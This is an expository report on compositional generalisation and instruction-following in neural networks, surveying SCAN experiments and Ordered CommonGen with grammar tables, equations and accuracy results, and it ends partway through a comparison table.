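# Compositional generalisation and instruction-following in language models: what SCAN and CommonGen show

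## The two abilities and how they come apart

Compositional generalisation is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of elements and rules that one has already learned. A child who knows "twice" and learns the verb "hop" can hop twice without being taught to. Instruction-following is the ability to produce an output that meets the explicit directives in a prompt (the text that a user gives to a language model), such as to write fewer than fifty words or to use four given nouns in a given order. A language model, which is a neural network that produces text by predicting each next token (a word or part of a word), may be good at one of these and poor at the other.

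Researchers measure the two abilities with different tests. SCAN, from 2018, is a small artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", used to test whether a network can interpret combinations that were left out of its training. In CommonGen, from 2020, a model writes a sentence using a few given everyday words. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) introduces Ordered CommonGen, which also specifies the order of the words, so that one task scores both abilities. The paper describes compositional generalisation as "the systematic combination of known elements in novel ways" and instruction-following as "the capacity to align generated outputs with explicit external directives".

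Novelty, in that wording, depends on what was in the model's training data, so one cannot tell whether an answer took compositional generalisation without knowing that data. Judging whether an output follows an instruction requires only the instruction and the output.

Formal definitions show the same difference. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines a compositional type as a particular choice of primitives (basic elements such as "jump" and "turn left") combined with a particular composition rule (such as doing one thing and then another, which "and" expresses). A proper test uses only types that are absent from training, $\mathcal{C}_{train} \cap \mathcal{C}_{test} = \emptyset$, but every primitive and rule in it must have occurred somewhere in training. In the paper's SCAN-style example, a model trained on "jump twice after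 run" and "run and turn left" is tested on "jump twice and turn left", for which the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. If "turn left" had been missing from training, a wrong answer would show only that the model didn't know the phrase.

For instruction-following, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) splits a prompt into a task description and a set of constraints $\{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$. An output follows the prompt if it satisfies every constraint, so a response that meets nine out of ten fails. This definition does not depend on what the model saw in training. A program can check some constraints, such as length or format, but others, such as style, need a judgement about meaning.

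### Systematicity and the verb "dax"

Compositional generalisation has its philosophical origin in systematicity, the property that anyone who can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle related ones. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well understand only one of them, because one can learn any line of a phrase book without learning the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that real speakers understand both because the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts, and the mind works on that structure.

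Neural networks, by contrast, learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections until their behaviour fits the statistics of their training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw nothing in that process to ensure that a network that can handle one combination can also handle related ones, and they concluded that networks were unsuitable as models of the mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts that they left open one possibility, that a network might implement a system of symbols, much as neurons might.

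Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, the paper that introduced SCAN, turned the argument into an experiment. Their illustration is an invented verb. Once a person learns what "to dax" means, that person understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax" at once. Lake and Baroni write the knowledge behind this as a rule:

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

Here *x* can be any verb, including one just learned, so a learner who has the rule in this form can understand "dax twice" without having seen an example of it.

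Systematicity is one part of compositionality. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) distinguishes it from productivity, the ability to handle expressions longer than any seen before, and from substitutivity, the ability to handle synonyms. *CompoST* (2025) takes a strict definition of systematicity from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, under which an agent that understands some complex expressions must also understand *all* the others that the same constituents and rules can form. A test can only sample these expressions, so a perfect score supports systematicity without establishing it, while a few odd errors count against it.

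People may not meet that standard either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) cites experiments in which people rely on heuristics that depart from strict rules, and argues that the remaining gap between networks and people is smaller than ever. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack human-like systematicity. Part of the disagreement is over whether networks should be expected to be as systematic as a person or perfectly systematic.

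### Training, prompting and held-out splits

What a network has "already learned" depends on how it was trained. A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so everything it can do comes from the experimenter's data. Lake and Baroni trained their networks this way. In each of 100,000 steps, the network received a command and produced a sequence of actions, and an algorithm then adjusted the parameters to make the correct sequence more likely.

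Pretraining also starts from random parameters but uses far more data: billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the model learns to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet suited to specific applications, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

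Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that matters most here, trains a model on directives paired with good responses. Usually, only errors in the response change the parameters. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as tasks with directives, and tested it on types of task left out of the tuning. It beat the larger GPT-3, which had not been instruction-tuned, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any worked examples. When they removed the directives but tuned on the same tasks, performance on new tasks was substantially worse, so practice at many tasks does not by itself account for the gain. However, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks.

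Behind the method is a mismatch that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, state plainly: predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings, and human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter version. (Raters' preferences cover more than compliance, of course. A truthful or well-written answer also wins votes.)

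A base model's mistakes are hard to interpret. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the error. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing that pattern, so we can't assume the answer is a failed attempt to comply.

A user can also put worked examples in the prompt. The model picks up the pattern from these examples without any change to its parameters.

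A held-out split keeps chosen combinations out of training and uses them as the test. A random split is a much weaker test, because the training data will usually include items very similar to each test item. Held-out splits work well for networks trained from scratch. With a pretrained model, the experimenter can keep a combination out of the fine-tuning data but can seldom be sure that it was absent from the web text used in pretraining. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that some sceptics think perhaps none of these networks generalises beyond its training distribution, and the distribution has simply grown large enough to include the test.

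### Two meanings of "instruction"

The literature uses "instruction" in two senses. Lake and Baroni call "dax twice and then dax again" an instruction. In a follow-up with human participants, *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), an instruction is a string of invented words, and the correct response is a row of coloured circles. In both papers, an instruction is an input whose meaning the learner has to work out from examples. A network trained from scratch on SCAN has no prior English, so "jump" is an arbitrary symbol to it, and "blicket" would work equally well. Its input doesn't include a direction to translate commands into actions, because training has already fixed that task.

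The instructions in instruction tuning differ from those in SCAN. The model could already handle the language of "Write a sentence that includes all these words" before the test began, but its output may not conform. This report therefore calls a SCAN input a *command* and an explicit requirement in a prompt a *directive*.

### Four small tasks

If a network trained only on SCAN receives "run twice", a command from its training data, it can produce the correct output from memory. The task involves no new combination and no directive, so success on it is not evidence of either ability.

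The same network could also be given "jump twice" when its training data contained "jump" only by itself, but included "run twice", "walk twice" and many other combinations. This is the "dax" case, and it requires almost nothing but compositional generalisation. If the network fails, as Lake and Baroni's nearly always did, one cannot call the failure disobedience, because there was no separate directive to disobey.

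Copying is the reverse case, since it requires instruction-following but little compositional generalisation. A pretrained model receives the words *dog, catch, throw, frisbee* and an instruction to repeat them in that order. The task requires no grammar to join the words and no scene in which they make sense, because the required sequence is already in the prompt. The exact string may never have occurred before, which perhaps makes the task slightly novel. But a model that returned *dog, throw, catch, frisbee* would have failed mainly at instruction-following, and it would be odd to cite the error as evidence about systematicity.

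The task that draws on both is the one from Ordered CommonGen: write a sentence with those four words in the specified order. Sakai and colleagues illustrate it with three outputs. "The dog catches a frisbee" leaves out *throw*. A sentence in which the dog catches the frisbee when a boy throws it has all four words, but *frisbee* comes too early. "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" succeeds. (Inflected forms count.)

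The out-of-order sentence is hard to diagnose because either ability could be at fault. It is good English and describes a sensible scene, so the model can evidently combine the words, and the most natural explanation is that it ignored the order. But it may instead have found no natural sentence in that order and written the nearest one it could, which would be a failure of composition. Sakai and colleagues therefore also run the prompt without the phrase "in the specified order". If adding the phrase moves the outputs towards the required order, the model is responding to the instruction, even if it makes other errors.

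### Is following a directive already an act of composition?

One may object that the separation is artificial, because an instruction that is new to a model is itself a new arrangement of known words. To follow "list three rivers in reverse alphabetical order, without using the letter e", a model must combine the meanings of the parts, which is compositional generalisation by definition. On this view, instruction-following includes compositional generalisation, and a test of new instructions is also a test of composition.

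The objection would gain support if models failed on directives because the combination was new, even though they could handle each part alone, or if training in composition improved how they followed unfamiliar directives. It would lose support if models disregarded directives that they could demonstrably interpret, or if some change to a model affected one ability but not the other. At most, the objection shows that following directives depends on composition, not the reverse, since the SCAN network that handles "jump twice" composes without following any directive.

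The best evidence in its favour comes from neuroscience. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained networks on simple laboratory tasks, such as responding in the direction of the stronger or the weaker of two stimuli. A pretrained language model turned a written instruction for each task into a list of numbers, which the network received along with the stimuli. The networks were trained on 45 of 50 tasks, then tested on the other five with only the instructions to guide them. The best ones averaged 83% correct at the first presentation. A network that received an arbitrary code instead of an instruction scored 39%, and one that received a hand-made description of each task's components scored 88%. When Riveland and Pouget substituted the instruction for a different task, the best networks' accuracy fell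 most, as expected if they relied on the instruction's meaning. Inside the networks, related tasks and related instructions had a similar geometry, and Riveland and Pouget conclude that language cues the recombination of practised skills.

That is close to what the objection predicts, but one control complicates it. A network that received only the counts of the words in each directive, with no word order and so no syntax, still averaged 64%, compared with 57% for a version that used a standard GPT-2 language model. Much of the improvement over the arbitrary code therefore requires little more than detecting whether "stronger" or "weaker" occurs. These are also small networks with 50 closely related tasks, which is quite different from a chatbot with an open-ended prompt.

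A robotics example shows that a system can reliably follow familiar directives but fail to follow them in combination. *APT* (2026) compares its own system with an existing one, π0.5, on two household-style jobs: storing items in a box, and picking up and placing objects. Both systems succeeded more than 80% of the time on each job, and both handled the directives when given one after the other. When the two directives were joined in a single prompt, π0.5 failed and the new system did not. This supports the objection for new or compound directives, but weakens it as a claim about directives in general.

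Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, compares dogs with chimpanzees. Dogs reliably use human pointing and gaze to choose the item a person wants, while chimpanzees often perform at chance without extensive training. Dogs do this without anything like compositional language. Kumar treats instruction-following as a distinct function for which selection can produce a bias. The example shows compliance without much composition, though pointing is a very simple directive and dogs would not be expected to follow complex ones.

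The most direct evidence for language models comes from Farajidizaji and Raina's *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026). They gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models ordinary questions, then the same questions with a directive to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer. Among the questions a model answered correctly under the ordinary directive, they measured how often it gave the same answer when the directive called for a different one. On a set of short informal texts, the smallest and largest models differed far more in compliance than in accuracy. The smallest (0.8 billion parameters) classified sentiment correctly 88% of the time, but repeated the true sentiment in 96% of the cases where it should have reversed it. The largest (27 billion) classified sentiment correctly 90% of the time and failed to reverse it in only 3% of cases.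 Compliance did not always improve with size, since on one set of arithmetic problems the largest model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

This separates knowing the answer from doing what the prompt requires, but it does not quite separate composition from compliance. "Classify the text, then return the opposite" combines two steps, and a small model might be unable to chain them. Farajidizaji and Raina did not test whether the small models could reverse a label with no text to classify, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. They did word each contrary directive in three ways, and for the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news the failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the wordings. If the difficulty lay only in chaining classification and reversal, the wording should not have made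 so large a difference, because the operation was the same each time.

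## SCAN: networks tested on command combinations kept out of training

In Lake and Baroni's SCAN, a network translates each command for moving an imaginary agent into a sequence of action symbols. The commands use 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn", the directions "left" and "right", and "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The output uses six symbols: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN.

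### The grammar and the scoring

Four of SCAN's five verbs can be used alone, but "turn" always needs a direction. Any of the five can take "left" or "right" ("jump left"), and "opposite" or "around" can come before the direction ("jump around left"). That makes 34 phrases. Each can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", making 102. A complete command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the language contains 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

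A short list of rules assigns the outputs. In the table, *u* is "walk", "look", "run" or "jump", and *x* and *y* are phrases of any kind.

| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| *u* left | LTURN, then *u* |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN, then *u* |
| *u* around left | LTURN, then *u*, four times over |
| *x* twice | *x*, *x* |
| *x* thrice | *x*, *x*, *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x*, then *y* |
| *x* after *y* | *y*, then *x* |

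"Turn left" becomes LTURN, "turn opposite left" becomes two LTURNs and "turn around left" becomes four. The rules for "right" are the same, with RTURN in place of LTURN.

Take "jump around left after jump twice":

1. "After" splits the command into *x* = "jump around left" and *y* = "jump twice", and puts the output of *y* first.
2. "Jump twice" is the output of "jump" two times: JUMP JUMP.
3. "Jump around left" is LTURN JUMP, four times over.
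4. The whole output is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

No command has a second reading. "Twice" applies only to the phrase just before it, so "jump and run twice" must be JUMP RUN RUN, and no command contains more than one "and" or "after". (The reverse does not hold: "walk and run" and "run after walk" have the same output.)

An answer counts as correct only if the entire sequence matches (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018, *Jump to better conclusions*), so a network that gets nine of the ten actions above right fails the command. Guessing almost never succeeds, so even a score of a few per cent means that the network has learned something.

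### 180 small recurrent networks

All the networks were recurrent, which was the usual design for translation at the time. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, that summarises the input so far. Lake and Baroni used them in pairs. The first network, the encoder, reads the command:

$$h_t = f_E(h_{t-1}, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current word and $h_t$ the hidden state after reading it. The last hidden state becomes the starting state $g_0$ of a second network, the decoder, which produces one action at a time, each time taking in its own previous state and the previous action:

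$$g_t = f_D(g_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The decoder continues until it produces a stop symbol. In this basic form, all the information the decoder receives about the command has to fit into one list of numbers. Some of the networks also had attention, which gives the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's states at every word of the command.

Lake and Baroni tested 180 network architectures so that a failure would not depend on an unlucky choice of design. The networks used simple recurrent units, LSTMs or GRUs; the last two have learned gates that control what the network keeps. They had one or two layers, with or without attention, and came in five sizes from 25 to 400 units per layer. Lake and Baroni also tried three levels of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. They ran each architecture five times per experiment from different random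 starting points.

They report two scores for each experiment. The first is for the architecture that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer, no attention and heavy dropout. The second is for whichever of the 180 architectures did best on that experiment, which is generous because the winner is picked after the results are known. The overall-best network got more than 99.5% of its training commands right in each of the main SCAN experiments, so its failures were not due to poor learning of the training data.

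These networks are tiny by current standards, and their scores show how recurrent networks from 2018 performed on this data, not how a present-day language model would perform.

### The random split

The first experiment trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the other 20%. The best network scored 99.8%, and the overall-best architecture scored 99.7%. The simple recurrent networks without attention never learned the task, scoring under 1.5% on the test and just as low on the training commands.

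Lake and Baroni then cut the training data. Trained on 1% of the commands, about 210, the overall-best network got about 5% of the new commands right. With 2% it got about 54% right, and with 4% about 93%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so a network with less data saw each command more often.

Getting 93% of a language right from 4% of it is, in a sense, strong evidence of compositional generalisation, since nearly every test command was new as a whole. But the parts already seen in training included whole phrases. SCAN has only 102 phrases without "and" or "after", and a random 2% sample contains some 400 commands, most with two of these phrases each. Lake and Baroni found that every such phrase in the test set for the 2% split had also occurred in training, about eight times on average. A learner could therefore get everything right by memorising what each of the 102 phrases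 means and learning how "and" and "after" join two of them, without knowing what "twice" means.

The network sometimes failed even when the phrases in a command had appeared in training. In the 1% split, only one test phrase was missing from training and the others had occurred about four times each, but the network scored about 5%. It needed training examples of each phrase in several settings before it could use that phrase in a new one.

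### Longer outputs

The second experiment divided the commands by the length of their outputs. The training set contained all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contained the other 3,920, which need between 24 and 48. One test command was "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions.

The best network, a small GRU with attention, scored 20.8%, and the overall-best architecture, an LSTM, scored 13.8%. To test whether the decoders had learned never to go past 22 actions, Lake and Baroni made them produce outputs of the correct length. Whenever a network tried to stop early, they ignored the stop symbol and took its next most likely action. The GRU's score rose to 60.2%, but the LSTM's rose only to 23.6%. Stopping too soon therefore accounted for a large part of the GRU's errors but only a small part of the LSTM's.

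Even with the output length supplied, the GRU's accuracy fell from 95.76% on commands requiring 24 actions to 22.8% on those requiring 48. All-or-nothing scoring explains only a small part of this decline. Longer answers have more places to go wrong, but if each action carried the same small, independent risk of error, doubling the length would lower accuracy only from 95.76% to about 92%.

Another possible reason is that most test commands contain a phrase the networks cannot have seen in training. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, which was too long for the training set, and the same is true of similar phrases with "walk", "look" or "run". A count based on the grammar shows that 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain such a phrase. The networks had seen "jump around left twice" and "turn around left thrice", so a learner with the rules in the table would have no difficulty.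 But most of the test commands involve both a new combination and a new length, and the score does not separate the effects of the two.

This may also explain why the overall-best network's accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions, which Lake and Baroni found striking. Very few of the 24-action commands contain one of the unseen phrases, and fewer than half of the 25-action ones do, but every 26-action command does. Lake and Baroni offer a different but compatible explanation. The network succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. In training, outputs of 20 or more actions had always come from commands of that length, never from ones as short as the four-word "jump around left thrice".

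### "Turn left" and "jump"

In the third experiment, the "dax" case, one command appears only by itself during training. Lake and Baroni used about 10% of all training steps for this command to ensure the network learned it well, then tested the network on every combination that contained it.

They ran this once with "turn left" as the isolated command and once with "jump", and the results could hardly have been more different:

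| Isolated command | Best of 180 architectures | Overall-best architecture |
|---|---|---|
| "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The rules of the language treat the two cases alike, but the training data show the two actions in different contexts. Even when "turn left" never appears in a longer command, many training outputs have LTURN before, after or between other actions, because "walk left" translates to LTURN WALK and "run around left" contains four LTURNs. In the other version, JUMP appears only in the one-symbol answer to "jump", so the network is never trained to produce it alongside another action.

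The "jump" test is also broader, but that cannot account for the gap in scores. The phrase "turn left" can combine only with "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after", whereas "jump" must also combine with "opposite", "around" and the directions. About 13% of the "jump" test commands use the bare verb with only the first four words, so a network that handled just these commands as well as it handled "turn left" would have scored nearly 12%.

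To see how the overall-best network represented commands, Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states in a typical run. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The training commands nearest to "run" were two other verbs, "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not placed "jump" among the verbs, so nothing it had learned about verbs carried over. In that run it got only two composed commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". In both, JUMP comes first, as it did in training, and the rest of the command is familiar.

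Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, accepts that a learner that has seen "jump" many times, but only on its own, could reasonably conclude that it does not combine with other words. Lake and Baroni had anticipated this possibility and added some composed "jump" commands to the training data. The overall-best network got 4.1% of the remaining composed commands right with four added, 15.3% with eight, 70.2% with 16 and 89.9% with 32. They concluded that lack of evidence was not the whole explanation, since four examples should be enough to show that "jump" behaves like "walk".

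However, how many examples a network needs depends heavily on how it is trained. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment but set aside some training data to decide when to stop training, which Lake and Baroni had not done. Their GRU with attention scored 12.5% with no composed "jump" commands in training and 58.2% with one.

### "I am daxy"

A miniature language may have peculiarities of its own, so Lake and Baroni also tested the idea on translation from English to French. They trained an LSTM with attention on 10,000 pairs of short sentences beginning with phrases such as "I am" and "they are". They added one sentence with an invented adjective, "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste"), repeated 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight new sentences containing "daxy", including "you are daxy", "he is not daxy" and "I am very daxy".

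The network got one of the eight right, "he is daxy". With "tired", a real adjective that had occurred in 80 different constructions, it got all eight, although only one of those sentences had been in the training data. Each sentence frame had occurred with 22 different predicates on average, so the frames were not the problem. Using 100 repetitions gave the same result as 1,000, while one or ten gave no correct translations. As with "jump", repeating the word in one context was not enough, and the network needed training on a variety of contexts.

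Lake and Baroni call this a proof of concept, and a test of eight sentences with one invented word can't show much more than that. The result also depended on the training method. Bastings and colleagues, again using a GRU and a better-chosen stopping point, got 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences right from English to French and 54.2% from French to English. Both scores are much higher than the earlier one in eight, though still well short of what a person would achieve.

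### Do the networks lack rules?

Lake and Baroni infer from the second and third experiments that the networks lack the ability to extract systematic rules from training data. They argue that the data contained everything a learner needed to form rules such as the one for *x* twice and apply them to "jump". A learner that forms rules should also improve all at once, when it finds the rule, whereas the networks improved gradually as examples accumulated.

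This account explains the networks' successes less well. Lake and Baroni stress that 99.8% accuracy on the random split and 90% on "turn left" are important positive results, and that they do not know what mechanism produced them. The phrase-book explanation covers the random split but not "turn left twice", which the network usually got right in combination with other phrases despite never having seen it.

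But the mistakes in the "turn left" experiment are the best evidence for their view, perhaps better than the near-zero score on "jump". In the run they examined, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that used "and" or "after" to join "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong, even though "turn left" was in its training data. A network that applied a rule for "and" to whatever stood on either side could not have made that mistake. Unfamiliarity with the action doesn't explain the mistake either, because LTURN was common in training.

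Two of the researchers who found the "jump" result soon offered a narrower interpretation. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) describe it as arguably a problem of quickly learning a good representation for a new word, more than strictly a failure of composition. The cosines also support this interpretation. If the encoder does not represent "jump" as a verb, a network could have a good rule for verbs and still fail to apply it to "jump". The experiment can't distinguish such a network from one that has no rule for verbs.

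There is also direct evidence that a network trained on SCAN can have something like symbolic structure inside it. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, took a GRU that scored 98.47% on the random split and tried to rewrite its encoding of each command as a sum of parts, one for each word:

$$e(S) = W \sum_{t} f_t \otimes r_t + b$$

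Here $f_t$ is a list of numbers representing the word, and $r_t$ is a list representing its role in the command, such as being the last word before "after". The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, so the result records which word fills which role. When they gave the decoder this reconstruction in place of the real encoding, it still produced the correct output 94.83% of the time. They also edited the encoding of "jump opposite left" by subtracting the part for "opposite" and adding the part for "around", aiming to get the output for "jump around left". Edits of this kind worked with high accuracy, even several in a row.

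So these networks do more than match surface patterns. But the network that Soulos and colleagues studied had seen every word in many combinations. They did not test whether its roles would apply to a word it had seen only by itself, which is where Lake and Baroni's networks failed. The roles they found were also rather specific to SCAN, since most of them encode a word's position within its half of the command. Such a scheme can work very well for the commands it was fitted to without being the general rule for *x* twice.

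The 2018 experiments are evidence that these networks did not learn rules that apply to any suitable word in any position, but they do not show that the networks failed to compose at all. Baroni similarly concluded that networks can handle a great deal of new language productively without systematic rules, and suggested that some of human language may work in the same way. Lake and Baroni had not tested people for comparison, but suspected that they would have no trouble with "jump".

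The scores also do not set a limit on neural networks in general. Lake and Baroni proposed, as one remedy, training a network on many learning problems governed by similar rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* trained a network along those lines, built from the standard components of a transformer (the design behind current language models), and it made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands. But the transformer design is not sufficient by itself. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained ordinary two-layer transformers from scratch on the original "jump" split, and they got none of the test commands right.

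## Later SCAN experiments: what makes the failure appear or disappear

The "jump" result could not show whether the network lacked a general rule for verbs or had one but did not treat "jump" as a verb. SCAN is easy to modify, so researchers could later test these and other explanations by keeping its basic design and changing the split, the network or the training data.

### Familiar words in new combinations

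Loula and colleagues tested the LSTM that had done best overall in 2018 on commands with no new words. They held out only combinations of words that each appeared often in training. In one split, the training data included "jump right" and "jump around left", but never a verb followed by "around right". A learner that treats "left" and "right" alike could work out the missing phrase.

| Held out of training | Accuracy |
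|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| any verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| any verb + "right" | 23.5% |
| any verb + "around right" | 2.5% |

("Any verb" excludes "turn". Leaving out its versions of the held-out phrases raised the scores.)

A poor representation of a new word can't explain the 2.5%, because none of the words was new. Length doesn't fully explain the failure either. The network had learned the longer commands "run opposite right" and "run around right", but it translated fewer than a quarter of commands like "run right" correctly. Some errors are odd in the same way as the 2018 errors on "turn left". The network correctly translated "jump right after walk around right" but not "walk around right" by itself, where it replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn.

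Loula and colleagues then added "around right" to the training data with a single verb, "look", and accuracy on "jump around right" became almost perfect. So the network could easily substitute one familiar verb for another in a pattern it had seen, but could not build the pattern from "around" and "right". It also needed many examples of the pattern. About 1,100 distinct commands contain "look around right". Training on 64 of them brought accuracy to about 70%, and accuracy peaked at 512.

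### SCAN in reverse

Bastings and colleagues questioned the successes on SCAN. The next action in SCAN depends on the command and hardly at all on the actions already produced, so a network can translate the command phrase by phrase, counting repetitions. To check this, they removed the connection that feeds each output back into the decoder. Without it, the networks still scored 100% on the random split, and the score of a GRU with attention on the "turn left" split rose from 59.1% to 90.8%.

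They therefore proposed NACS, which is SCAN backwards: the network receives the actions and writes a command. Any command that would produce those actions counts as correct. Four LTURNs, for example, can become "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". Having written "turn opposite left", the network must add "twice", but having written "turn around left", it must stop. Similarly, WALK RUN can become "walk and run" or "run after walk", so the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which verb came first. Bayes' rule expresses the difference:

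$$p(\text{command} \mid \text{actions}) \propto p(\text{actions} \mid \text{command})\; p(\text{command})$$

The first factor on the right is the original SCAN task, which is simple. The second is the probability of the command, which makes each word of the output depend on the others.

On the random split of NACS, the intact GRU scored 99.8% and the cut GRU scored 51.2%. On "turn left", they scored 55.9% and 16.9%, so the cut GRU, which had done better on SCAN, did much worse on the reversed task. Neither got any "jump" items right. With 32 composed "jump" examples added to training, the intact GRU reached only 42.0% on NACS, compared with 99.6% on SCAN.

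The cut networks' method is a fair way to solve SCAN, since SCAN's own rules work phrase by phrase. But a high score on SCAN is weak evidence that a network can compose an output whose parts constrain one another, as the words of a sentence do.

### Convolutional networks

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, kept the "jump" split but replaced the recurrent network with a convolutional one. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every window of a few neighbouring words, rather than reading one word at a time, and stacked layers of filters cover longer stretches. Theirs scored 69.2% on "jump" and 56.7% on "around right", compared with 1.2% and 2.5% for the best LSTMs.

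These scores come from the best of about 2,500 combinations of settings, but the choice of settings matters fairly little, since the single combination that did best across the splits still averaged 60.7% and 53.3%. The difference in size complicates the comparison more, because the best convolutional network had about four times as many parameters as the best LSTM. The convolutional network scored close to zero on SCAN's length split. It learns a separate code for each position in a sequence, and these codes did not carry over to positions beyond the training lengths.

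Dessì and Baroni found that the network's errors were spread fairly evenly across words. They had first suspected that it had learned some rules and missed others, perhaps "twice" but not "thrice", which would have made the errors cluster around particular words. The network handled "jump left after walk" correctly but failed on "jump left after run". On the other split, it handled "run around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right". "Walk" and "run" play identical roles in SCAN, so a missing rule for some other word can't produce this pattern.

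A network can therefore get more than half of these commands right without learning SCAN's rules. Baroni compares this with an experiment in which one network described objects to another in a code that the two developed together. For new objects, some codes with little compositional structure worked as well as more compositional ones.

It is less clear which part of the convolutional design helps. Dessì and Baroni expected wide filters to favour general templates, and the widest filters worked best on "jump". However, the best decoder on "around right" had the narrowest possible filter, which they could not explain.

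### Separating syntax from meaning

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, started from a hypothesis about the cause. In an ordinary recurrent network with attention, the encoder's state for a word mixes the word's meaning with its context. The only context in which training presents "jump" is no context at all. They therefore built a network that keeps two lists of numbers for each word, and it works as follows:

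1. A "semantic" stream converts word $j$ into a list $m_j$ without using any other word. "Jump" gets the same list in every command.
2. A "syntactic" stream, an LSTM that reads the command in both directions, produces a second list $h_j$. It joins the state just before the word to the state just after it, so it describes the word's surroundings and leaves out the word itself.
3. For each output $i$, the decoder compares its own state $s_i$ with every $h_j$ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:
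$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_i \cdot h_k)}$$
4. It chooses the action from the weighted meanings alone, $d_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} m_j$.
5. It updates its state from the weighted syntactic lists, $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$, and goes on to the next action.

Suppose the decoder has learned from "walk twice" to attend to the first word for two steps. In "jump twice", the first word has the same context and therefore the same syntactic list, so the decoder attends to "jump" for both steps and the semantic stream supplies JUMP each time. The separation is incomplete because the syntactic list for "twice" includes a state that already depends on "jump".

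Russin and colleagues' network averaged 78.4% on the "jump" split over 25 runs, with a median of 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. The researchers suggest that small differences between runs in how the network encodes "jump" have large effects on longer commands. The network scored 99.9% on the "turn left" split, but only 15.2% on the length split.

When the semantic stream was also allowed to use word order, as a test of the hypothesis, the "jump" average fell to 42.3%. The standard deviation was 33 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Letting the syntactic stream directly influence the choice of action did little harm (88.7%). The network seems to benefit from having some representation of each word that doesn't depend on context, even if the two streams are not strictly separate.

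Russin and colleagues gave the network no grammar, but their assumption happens to fit SCAN exactly, because every action in the output comes from a single word. JUMP comes from "jump" and LTURN from "left", while the remaining words affect only order and repetition. In ordinary translation, however, how a word should be translated often depends on the words around it.

### Five tests of compositionality

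The two-stream network did far better on "jump" than earlier recurrent networks but no better on length, which suggests that the two splits measure different things. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) divided compositionality into five properties and tested each separately. They compared an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer on an artificial language of string edits, in which "repeat A B C" becomes A B C A B C.

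| Test | What the network must do | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Handle pairs of known operations that never occurred together in training | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Handle sequences longer than any in training | 30% | 31% | 50% |
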